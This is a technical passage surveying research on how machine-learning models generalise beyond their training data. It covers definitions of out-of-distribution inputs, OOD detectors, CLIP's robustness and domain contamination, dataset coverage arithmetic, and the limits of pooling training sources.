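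Theoretical support for the idea is also limited. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to new ones if the training environments are numerous and varied enough, but they had no such proof for neural networks. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can use the right features on almost all of its training data and incur almost no penalty, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on inputs from an environment far from the ones it trained on.

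These comparisons are old, but later work has not overturned them. In their 2025 criticism of the benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues still say that plain training is often the most accurate method on shifted data.

A company that keeps its environments separate can still use them for testing, whatever training method it uses. It can train on five cities, test on the sixth, and repeat this for each city in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that using such a test to choose a model assumes that the known and future environments are drawn from a single distribution over environments. This is the homogeneity assumption again, applied to cities instead of photographs. Even if the six cities were independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 55 percentage points for the average error rate across cities, because there are only six of them.

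## How to tell whether an input lies outside the training data

A company that trains a classifier on five cities and tests it on a sixth treats the sixth as outside the training data, although many of its streets may look like those in the other five. Researchers call such test data out-of-distribution (OOD), but they use several criteria to decide what counts. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

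### Five criteria and one photograph

Suppose one of the car maker's customers drives in Norway, where the company has never taken photographs. The camera records a straight, empty road on a clear day, much like thousands of roads in the training set. Five common criteria give different verdicts on this photograph:

| Criterion | The photograph is outside if | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Support | the training distribution gives it zero probability | inside |
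| Convex hull | no weighted average of training photographs equals it | outside |
| Nearest example | even the most similar training photograph is far from it | inside |
| Density | photographs like it were rare in training | inside |
| Source | people regard its origin as different | outside |

Nobody can check directly whether an input lies outside the support of the training distribution P, because nobody knows P. The answer depends on what we assume about P. Every possible image has some probability, and so lies inside the support, if we assume that every camera adds a little random noise to each pixel, but every new photograph lies outside if we count only the training photographs themselves.

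Judging an input by its distance from the training data, or by the density of the training data around it, requires a cut-off and a way to compare images. Two photographs of the same road, taken a metre apart, can differ in almost every pixel. Researchers therefore often compare features, the numbers a network computes before its final output. Whether an input counts as outside the training data then depends on what that network has learned.

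Another problem with density is that the most probable outcome may be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would conclude that the coin had changed. Similarly, a density model can assign a higher density to a blank grey image than to any real photograph.

### Whether every prediction is extrapolation

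A prediction is commonly defined as interpolation if the new point is inside the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolation if it is outside. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that above roughly 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. To see why in a simplified case, suppose each photograph consists of 100 independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical photograph is then about √100 = 10 units from the centre. Along the line from the centre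 through a new photograph, the positions of the training photographs follow the same bell curve, so the furthest of 50,000 is only about 4.2 units out, while the new photograph is at 10. No weighted average can be further along the line than the furthest training photograph, so the new one is outside the hull. It would take around 10²³ training photographs for one of them to reach 10.

The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts this number at about 2^(d/2)/d for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, or 11 trillion points when d is 100.

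This problem can persist even when a few underlying variables determine most of an image's content. In simulations, points on a curve that bent through many dimensions still needed exponentially many examples, even though a single variable determined each point's position. Similarly, the angle of the hand determines the whole picture in photographs of a one-handed clock, but averaging a photograph taken at twelve o'clock with one taken at one o'clock produces two faint hands rather than one hand halfway between them.

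Tests on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet agreed with the theory. As Balestriero and colleagues included more pixels, the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero. The share also fell as they included more features from a network trained on ImageNet. Depending on the dataset, 90% to 95% of test images were inside the hull with 10 of the network's 512 features, chosen at random, and 0% to 14% were inside with 30.

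By this definition, almost every prediction from a modern image classifier is extrapolation. Because these classifiers still work well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Distance to the training data

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull had been computed in the wrong space. If we describe each clock photograph by its angle, half past twelve does lie between twelve and one. To find such a description for real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot took the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer, just before the network's answer, and trained a second network to compress and reconstruct them. Compressing them to eight or even four numbers left the original network's accuracy almost unchanged, and more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.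 In the compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

This result applies only to the compressed space, and the argument about high dimensions still holds for the raw layer. The result also depends on the amount of compression. With the same images and network, but 16 numbers instead of eight, only about half of the test images were inside.

The two criteria could be compared in the 16-number case, where images closer to a training example were more likely to be classified correctly, whether or not they were inside the hull. Once distance was taken into account, hull membership had no reliable effect. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks do interpolate, in the looser sense that they do well near their training examples and worse further away.

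The experiments used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one group of poorly performing networks did not follow the pattern for some measures of distance. Measuring distance in the last hidden layer is also somewhat circular, because that distance partly measures the network's own uncertainty. Training separates the classes in that layer, so an image far from every training example there is probably hard for the network to classify.

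### A hull around whole sources

One can also draw a hull around whole distributions instead of single examples. A test distribution is inside the hull if it is a mixture of the training distributions, and outside otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses "extrapolation" to mean going outside this hull.

In the coloured-digit experiment, colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so any mixture of the two gives a figure between 80% and 90%. The test environment, at 10%, is outside that range but on the same straight line, because 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. Error rates can be calculated with the same weights. A classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in training, so its error rate in the test environment is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%. A classifier that uses only shape has an error rate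 of 25% in all three environments.

The method penalises differences in risk between environments because risks that are equal in training stay equal everywhere along the line. This can help when deployment exaggerates a difference that already exists between the training sources, but not when it brings a kind of change that none of them contains.

### New materials that were not new to the model

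People's judgement of what is new can be a poor guide to what is hard for a model. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three databases of crystalline materials. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

One materials study held out one group of materials at a time and trained on the rest. Three of its rules grouped materials by whether they contained a given element, any element from a given row of the periodic table, or any element from a given column. The other three grouped them by crystal symmetry, at finer or coarser levels of classification. After excluding groups with fewer than 200 materials, the study had more than 700 tasks. A chemist might expect a model trained without any iron compounds to do badly on them.

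Most of the tasks turned out to be easy. On one database, a neural network explained more than 95% of the variation in energy for 85% of the held-out elements, and XGBoost, a much simpler method, did so for 68%. The neural network also exceeded 95% on every held-out group in the finest classification by symmetry.

To find out why, the researchers examined how the models represented the materials. They projected each representation onto a two-dimensional map, estimated how densely the training materials covered each part of it, and counted a test material as inside if the density at its position was above a fixed threshold. They report that most tasks consisted largely of materials in well-covered regions. These are examples from different databases and models:

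| Held-out group | Share inside the training data's representation |
|---|---|
| Elements in row 5 of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

For oxygen, the model explained over 90% of the variation among the few materials inside and almost none among those outside.

Magnesium compounds can lie within the range of the training data even when the training set contains no magnesium. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its row, its column and how strongly it attracts electrons, so they can use neighboring elements to make predictions about a missing one. A language model that read descriptions of the crystals, and had to learn any similarity between element names from text, was the worst of the models on most held-out elements. Crystal symmetry is also a misleading guide, because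 a slight distortion can move a crystal into another symmetry class. Removing every cubic crystal from the training set therefore leaves many that are nearly cubic.

More training data helped on the easy tasks but not on the few hard ones. With fluorine held out, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made predictions for fluorine compounds worse. With hydrogen held out of the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million materials increased the average error about fivefold. The smaller training set gave errors centred near zero, while the larger ones gave consistent overestimates. Li, Rubungo and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to chemistry, since the relation between composition and energy is different for hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine. Training on more examples of other materials fits the model more closely to a relation that does not hold for these elements.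 The researchers leave the root cause for future work.

The shares in the table depend on the density threshold and on the two-dimensional map. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight popular methods for reducing the number of dimensions in data, and all of them made points outside the convex hull of the other points look as if they lay inside it. The density estimates were also only loosely related to individual errors, although the average error was higher in sparse regions. The results on hydrogen and fluorine do not depend on the map, because they compare errors directly.

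### What OOD detectors measure

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each incoming input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It has to work before anyone knows the correct label. Two common types are feature-based detectors, which measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and confidence-based detectors, which flag an input if a classifier assigns a low probability even to the most likely label.

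Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A feature-based detector scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

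A classifier's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether an input lies outside its training data. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier rightly has low confidence in any single label, even though the photographs come from the same collection as its training data. Confidence-based detectors scored only about 0.6 at separating these photographs from images of new kinds of object. A classifier can also have high confidence on kinds of input it was never trained on. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from outside the training data.

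Knowing the training density p(x) is not enough to identify outside inputs either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input comes from another distribution Q depends on q(x)/p(x), the same ratio that importance weighting uses. Suppose training inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside inputs follow one centred on 2. A perfect model of the training density treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, but 2 is far more likely to come from outside. A wrong model centred far to the left detects the outside inputs better, because it gives 2 a lower density than −2.

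The ratio requires some idea of Q, so whether an input counts as outside the training data depends on the alternative it is compared with. A natural remedy is to train the classifier with an extra label for everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues tried this with a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then handled bottles and cans correctly, but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines.

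Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the more practical objection that a model can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and misclassify a familiar one. When they brightened test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step marks an obvious boundary of the training distribution. The network still recognised one cat at the highest brightness, but misclassified a frog in an unaltered photograph.

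They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every outside image and no others, in 54 combinations of network and test data. Even when the outside images showed new kinds of object, which the network could not label correctly, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. With altered images, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers. The exact percentages depend on how many outside images each test includes, but no OOD detector can avoid the problem, because it is designed to detect outside images rather than errors on ordinary ones.

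Guérin and colleagues propose judging out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors by how well they catch the model's errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns systems that use cameras to land aircraft, also distinguishes detecting OOD inputs from detecting errors, and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

The two criticisms lead to different remedies. Li, Lu and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, which is what a biologist looking for unknown species needs. Guérin and colleagues want methods that predict mistakes, which the car maker needs when deciding when to hand control back to the driver. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images is a common way to improve detection, but when Li, Lu and colleagues did this,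 the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

### Language models and undisclosed training data

These criteria are even harder to apply to large language models. Developers often do not disclose what is in the huge collections of text they train on, so outsiders cannot look for the nearest training example or estimate how common a kind of text was. Web data may also include the kinds of example that a tester means to hold out. Checking whether an input appears word for word in the training data helps little, because almost no long paragraph does.

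Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided these difficulties by training their own model on data they knew. They trained a 25-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. The model processed text one letter at a time, so a misspelling could not change how the text was divided into units. They then put single-letter errors into a chosen share of the words. The misspelled stories were outside the training data in a clear sense, because the training data contained no text of that kind.

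To measure the effect of misspellings inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "concepts" from a long list. The number of active concepts rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word was misspelled. The researchers also scored misspelled stories based on the concepts and on how well they reproduced the activity. Further training on the highest-scoring stories taught the model to handle errors somewhat better than training on the lowest-scoring ones.

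They also put errors into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. With errors in only 5% of words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano's from 91.3% to 86.5%. All three models are now old.

Suresh and colleagues also describe these questions as OOD, but the evidence is weaker than for the stories. The web is full of typing errors, so the training data must have contained many of them. The drop in accuracy shows that the errors do harm, but it doesn't show that they are unfamiliar. Some of the drop may come from lost information, since one wrong letter in a technical term can make a question ambiguous. The number of active concepts in Llama also rose, which is evidence of unusual processing but not of what the training data lacked.

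### Choosing "outside" images by their difficulty

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for models that answer questions about images. Most developers do not release their training data, and the data cover an open-ended range of objects, so a tester cannot pick a category known to be absent from them. *OODBench* therefore treats an object as outside the training data if models are unlikely to have learned it well, either because it is marginal to the scene or because it has an unusual form. A bicycle half hidden behind a parked van might qualify, even though bicycles are common.

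They took photographs with labelled objects from four public collections, two of them street scenes recorded for research on self-driving cars. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label matched its photograph. A pair of photograph and label became a candidate if the score was very low or if a wrong label scored higher, and people checked samples of the results. Pairs flagged by one model formed a "simple" set and pairs flagged by both formed a "hard" set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, which ask whether a photograph does or does not contain a given object. Guessing would give 50%. These are the accuracies of five of the ten models tested:

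| Model | Ordinary pairs | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

Every model did much worse on the flagged pairs. Lin and colleagues write that accuracy for all models falls from the ordinary pairs to the simple set and again to the hard set, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one. Harder questions, such as those that require counting objects, lowered accuracy further. GPT-4o counted correctly 48% of the time on the ordinary pairs and 36% on the hard set.

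It is less clear that the photographs are outside any model's training data. For models with known training data, Lin and colleagues estimated that very little of it matched the flagged pairs. For closed models such as GPT-4o, their evidence is the fall in accuracy. But they had selected the pairs for being difficult for two other models, and a small or half-hidden object is hard to recognise even for a model trained on many similar ones. They also tried using one to four scoring models and chose two, partly because two gave the lowest accuracies. That choice assumes that harder images are further outside the training data.

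Many of the photographs in OODBench would count as inside the training data if judged by their source. Some come from the validation part of COCO, which Lin and colleagues list among the datasets often used to build such models. A low score on OODBench is good evidence that a model overlooks marginal or oddly shaped objects, which matters if the model is used in a car. But if the objects are just hard to make out, collecting more photographs of the same kind may not help.

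## Whether very large and varied data cover the cases a model will meet

The definition of "outside the training data" would matter much less if models rarely received inputs outside it. Public collections of captioned web images now contain billions of images, including photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of almost everything. According to the coverage view, enough data like this includes every kind of case a model will receive, so deployment only changes how often each kind occurs. The support of the deployment distribution Q then lies inside the support of the training distribution P.

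In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on how large models learn to represent their inputs, Zhai (2025) assumes covariate shift and divides it into two types. In domain generalisation, the deployment data may include inputs outside the support of the training distribution, while in subpopulation shift they are all inside it. Zhai argues that studying subpopulation shift is enough for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. One reason given is that the training set is so large that a test example is very unlikely to be missing from it. The other is that developers usually train a model further on data from a new field before using it there. The first reason is plausible for kinds of photograph, such as dogs on beaches, but not for individual images.

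Models trained on web data may succeed because the data cover the cases they meet, but varied data might also teach them features that work on kinds of cases the data lack. The difference would matter to the car maker. Its classifier's record in snow is some evidence of how it will handle sandstorms if it has learned to find people in any weather, but no evidence if it copes with snow only because the training set contains snow.

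### What coverage would guarantee

Under covariate shift, if Q stays inside the support of P and no importance weight q(x)/p(x) is larger than some number M, then

R_Q ≤ M·R_P

If the car maker's customers drove only at night, night photographs would be ten times as common as in training, so an overall error rate of 3.8% could rise to at most 38%. The actual figure would be 20%. A much better model, with an overall error rate of 0.1%, could be wrong at most 10% of the time on a kind of case that makes up 1% of the training distribution. But if that kind makes up only one case in 100,000, the bound is far above 100% and therefore useless. A model trained on data that include every kind of case can therefore have a very low average error and still fail completely on the rare kinds.

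Zhai accepts that generalisation under distribution shift is "extremely hard", even inside the support, and shows that giving rare cases more weight in training can leave the final model unchanged. This happens with a linear model that has more adjustable numbers than training examples and is trained by gradient descent, which changes the numbers in small steps that reduce the error. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the model's numbers. If no training input is a combination of the others, only one such sum makes the model fit every label exactly. Training until the error is zero therefore produces the same model for any choice of weights, as long as each weight settles at a nonzero value.

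In Zhai's demonstration with five images of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, plain training, importance weighting and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worst group all produced the same model. The methods produced different models only when a strong penalty on large parameters prevented an exact fit. Zhai extends the analysis to very wide neural networks. The analysis applies less directly to a model trained on a web-sized dataset for only one or a few passes, because such a model usually doesn't fit every example exactly.

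### The arithmetic of rare cases

How many kinds of case does a large dataset miss? Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on German ciphers during the Second World War, found a simple way to estimate this from the data. Suppose someone sorts a million street scenes into kinds, and 20,000 of the kinds contain exactly one scene each. Take one scene out of the million at random, and check whether the other 999,999 include another of its kind. They don't for exactly 20,000 of the million scenes, or 2%. If the scenes are exchangeable, the next scene to arrive is in almost the same position as the one taken out, so about 2% of new scenes will be of a kind that the dataset lacks. In general,

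share of new cases of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

The share of scenes that are of unseen kinds falls as the dataset grows, at a rate that depends on how common the rare kinds are. Suppose that, among the rarer kinds, the k-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/k². A dataset of n scenes typically includes the kinds whose frequency is above about 1/n, so it covers k up to some multiple of √n. The frequencies of all the kinds after the K-th add up to a multiple of 1/K. The unseen share is therefore proportional to 1/√n, and a hundred times more data cuts it only tenfold. If it were 2% with a million scenes, it would be 0.2% with 100 million and 0.02% with ten billion. Even at 0.02%, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet one new scene a minute would meet about 12 scenes of an unseen kind every hour. If the frequencies are proportional to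 1/k^1.5 instead, there are more rare kinds, and a hundred times more data cuts the unseen share less than fivefold.

These figures depend on how finely one sorts the scenes. With fine enough distinctions, every scene is the only one of its kind, and the estimate is 100%. The estimate also assumes that new scenes come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it can't account for new inventions, as electric scooters once were, that appear after the company collects its data. A model may also handle an unseen kind of scene well because it resembles familiar ones, or handle badly a kind it has seen once. So although the arithmetic shows that large datasets can easily have gaps, it takes experiments to find out how much those gaps matter.

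### Where CLIP's robustness came from

The most detailed experiments concern CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the benchmark's own examples. CLIP and most of the models below are now old, but they are still useful for this question because other researchers rebuilt CLIP with public data, which they could search and alter.

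CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models when the test images changed. On the replication of ImageNet by Recht and colleagues, most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points, and CLIP lost 6. It also did far better on sketches and on objects photographed from odd angles. Because accuracy on ordinary and altered images usually rises together, researchers measure how far a new model lies above the line for ImageNet-trained models:

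effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of CLIP's high effective robustness. Earlier studies, including the one by Miller and colleagues, had already ruled out the number of images, and the paper tests the other four.

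| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | random subsets of the same data | none |
| Captions in training | the same 463,622 ImageNet images, with captions or with class labels | none |
| Wording of the texts at test time | over a hundred combinations of wordings | none beyond what lower accuracy explains |
| Training by matching pairs | several methods of this type, on ImageNet images alone | little or none |
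| Training distribution | 15 million images from the website Flickr | clear gain |

The gain from the Flickr images did not depend on language. Fang and colleagues trained one network on the images alone, then labeled some of them by searching their captions for class names. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. They concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. The experiments are good evidence that the distribution mattered, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity, because Flickr images differ from ImageNet in many ways.

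Adding a source of training data can lower a model's effective robustness, which counts against diversity as the cause. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of captioned images, among them Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. For example, Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness for objects in unusual positions. When a model was trained on 7.5 million images each from Flickr and from LAION, a collection gathered from across the web, its effective robustness was between those of models trained on either source alone. The same was true of a model trained on all 30 million images from the two sources. The larger dataset may well have made the model more accurate overall, since effective robustness measures only the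 distance from the line.

### Removing images that resemble the tests

The altered test sets were designed for models trained on ImageNet, which contains few sketches, whereas CLIP's training data came from across the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in the training data and 35% of those without a close counterpart.

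Researchers tested whether CLIP's success on sketches came from training images that resembled the test sketches. They started with a set of 201 million images. For each test sketch, they removed every image that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet image was, measuring similarity with CLIP's own image features. This removed about 8.3 million images, many of which were not near-duplicates. After retraining, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%, so most of CLIP's advantage remained. The researchers concluded that CLIP was using the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

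Size alone is a poor measure of a dataset's coverage, because much of the data may have no bearing on a given use. In one experiment, training images unlike the test images contributed very little to accuracy, and discarding the least similar half of the dataset did not reduce it.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also pointed out a limit of their experiment. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, cars and chairs. The model might have combined what it learned about sketches with what it learned about dogs from photographs. A fair test of an unseen style would need a training set without any sketches, and they thought it unclear what counts as one, such as whether a tattoo does.

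### Domain contamination

A year later, an overlapping group ran that test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways training data can spoil a test. In sample contamination, the training data contain copies of test images. In domain contamination, they contain other images of the kind the test was meant to hold out, such as sketches of different objects. The 2023 experiment dealt only with sample contamination.

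They separated natural images from renditions by texture. Images with fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as drawings, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION by hand, with a third category for ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. To keep each set clean, they accepted only images that a classifier could place with 98% precision, so about 2% of the accepted images would be wrong. By this strict standard, at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images, were renditions. The 2023 training set still contained at least 11 million renditions after the lookalike images were removed.

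Many of the test sets were mixed as well, so they removed the natural images from the rendition tests and the renditions from the natural ones. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, with different mixtures. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
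| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random images from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images in the training data with renditions, such as drawings, more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. When CLIP was trained without renditions, its effective robustness on them dropped to roughly the level of models trained on ImageNet, so most of its apparent ability to generalize from photographs to drawings had come from training on drawings.

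Coverage worked very well as a remedy in this experiment, so someone who needs a model to recognise drawings should add drawings to the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that fewer drawings are needed when the training set already contains many photographs, so the model learns something useful about drawings from photographs, even though photographs can't replace them.

Explaining CLIP's record by coverage makes it less impressive. Sketches were already familiar to CLIP, so its high scores on them are weak evidence that it can handle kinds of image missing from its training data, although researchers had interpreted them that way. The scores also can't show that nothing important is missing, because the test designers chose common styles that any large sample of the web would include.

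The photograph-only model still scored 17.8%, far above guessing among hundreds of labels, so it did generalise to some extent. That score may be slightly too high, since about 2% of its 57 million training images may not have been purely natural. On most rendition tests, photograph-only models scored about 40% as high as models trained on random LAION images, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the ratio to hold for larger datasets too. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it remains uncertain because the largest current datasets are many times bigger than those tested.

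Two studies from 2025 examine how models handle new combinations of familiar parts. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected images showing combinations of objects that never occur together in the training data. They could accurately predict CLIP's performance on these images from how often each individual object appeared in that data. This supports the coverage view, because a dataset might need to cover only the objects, which are far fewer than their combinations.

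Models seem to combine styles less reliably than objects. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares models trained on no sketches with models trained on sketches of some classes and tested on sketches of the rest. The second group sometimes did worse, even though having seen some sketches should have made the task easier. These models may have learned to associate sketches with the classes they had seen sketched. Both groups needed training on a variety of styles to succeed. This supports the more hopeful reading of the CLIP results, that variety helps beyond the cases it directly covers.

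### How many examples a model needs

A dataset can include a kind of case without including enough examples for a model to learn it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five public training sets. The concepts were mostly objects, such as kinds of fish, along with some scenes and activities. An occurrence counted only if both the caption and the image contained the concept. They then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. On average, performance followed

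accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(number of training images showing the concept)

where a and b depend on the model and the task. If b were 10 percentage points, then raising accuracy on a concept from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many images of it.

A common concept may also have more training images that resemble the test images, which would produce the same trend. To check this, researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and retrained on the rest. Accuracy fell a lot, but a concept's frequency in the training data still predicted it. The trend also appeared in models trained on entirely synthetic images and captions.

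In all five datasets, most of the images showed a small number of common concepts, and a large share of the concepts were rare. The same concepts tended to be rare in each dataset, even though different groups had collected and filtered the datasets in different ways. Adding another web crawl would therefore leave most of the gaps in coverage. Udandarao and colleagues put the rare concepts into a new test called "Let It Wag!", and the models they tried did much worse on it than usual.

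These findings make the street-scene example less encouraging. Suppose a model needs about 100 examples of a kind of scene to learn it. With a million scenes and frequencies proportional to 1/k², as before, only 2% of new scenes would be of an unseen kind, but about 23% would be of a kind with fewer than 100 examples. A hundred times more data would reduce the 23% to 2.3%. The threshold is artificial, because accuracy rises gradually, but for any threshold the share of poorly learned cases is larger than the share of unseen ones.

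Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, give some reason for optimism. They found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on how common the class was than it did for ordinary classifiers, which learn from class labels. The dependence also weakened as the training data grew. They traced part of the effect to the way CLIP trains. An ordinary classifier compares each image with every class, so common classes always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares an image only with the captions in the current batch. In one of their datasets, a batch of 1,024 captions included only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. Ordinary classifiers also became less biased towards common classes when they were trained against a random selection of classes at each step.

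These results are compatible with those of Udandarao and colleagues, who averaged accuracy over concepts of similar frequency. Averaging shows the trend but hides how far individual concepts depart from it. Frequency can have a strong effect on average even when models do well on many rare classes, and it can affect CLIP, though less than other models. Both groups studied models with fixed training methods, so a developer could also reduce the problem by choosing data differently. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest balancing how often different objects appear, which should improve accuracy without a larger dataset.

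### Sources left out of the pool

More data may also fail to help with cases unlike any of the training sources. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, call data out-of-distribution if their distribution is not a mixture of the training distributions. They trained small networks to tell birds from cats in pictures that were upright or rotated by 60 degrees, then tested them at other angles. As the training set grew, error fell steadily for small rotations but not for large ones, where it stayed fairly high. Networks trained on one part of an image collection, however, did improve steadily with more data when tested on another part from a different source. The networks were tiny by current standards, one with 120,000 parameters, but the result for large rotations agrees with the experiments on crystals in which more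 training data worsened predictions for hydrogen and fluorine compounds.

A study from July 2026 found a similar problem in software that tries to detect AI-written text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained detectors based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on four public benchmarks. One consists of peer reviews, one of academic writing, and two of mixed genres. The detectors did very well on new texts from the benchmark they had trained on. Shen and colleagues then held out each benchmark in turn and trained on the other three together. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random AI-written text above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing:

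| Test benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on the other three, pooled | Trained on the best one of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MIRAGE (mixed) | 0.976 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| FAID (academic) | 0.997 | 0.828 | 0.920 |
| MAGE (mixed) | 0.982 | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Pooling the training data worked for peer reviews but left a large gap for the other three. On FAID, the detector trained on the pooled data did worse than one trained on MIRAGE alone, which has only 1,000 training texts. As with the mixtures of image sources, adding data from other sources reduced the benefit of a useful one.

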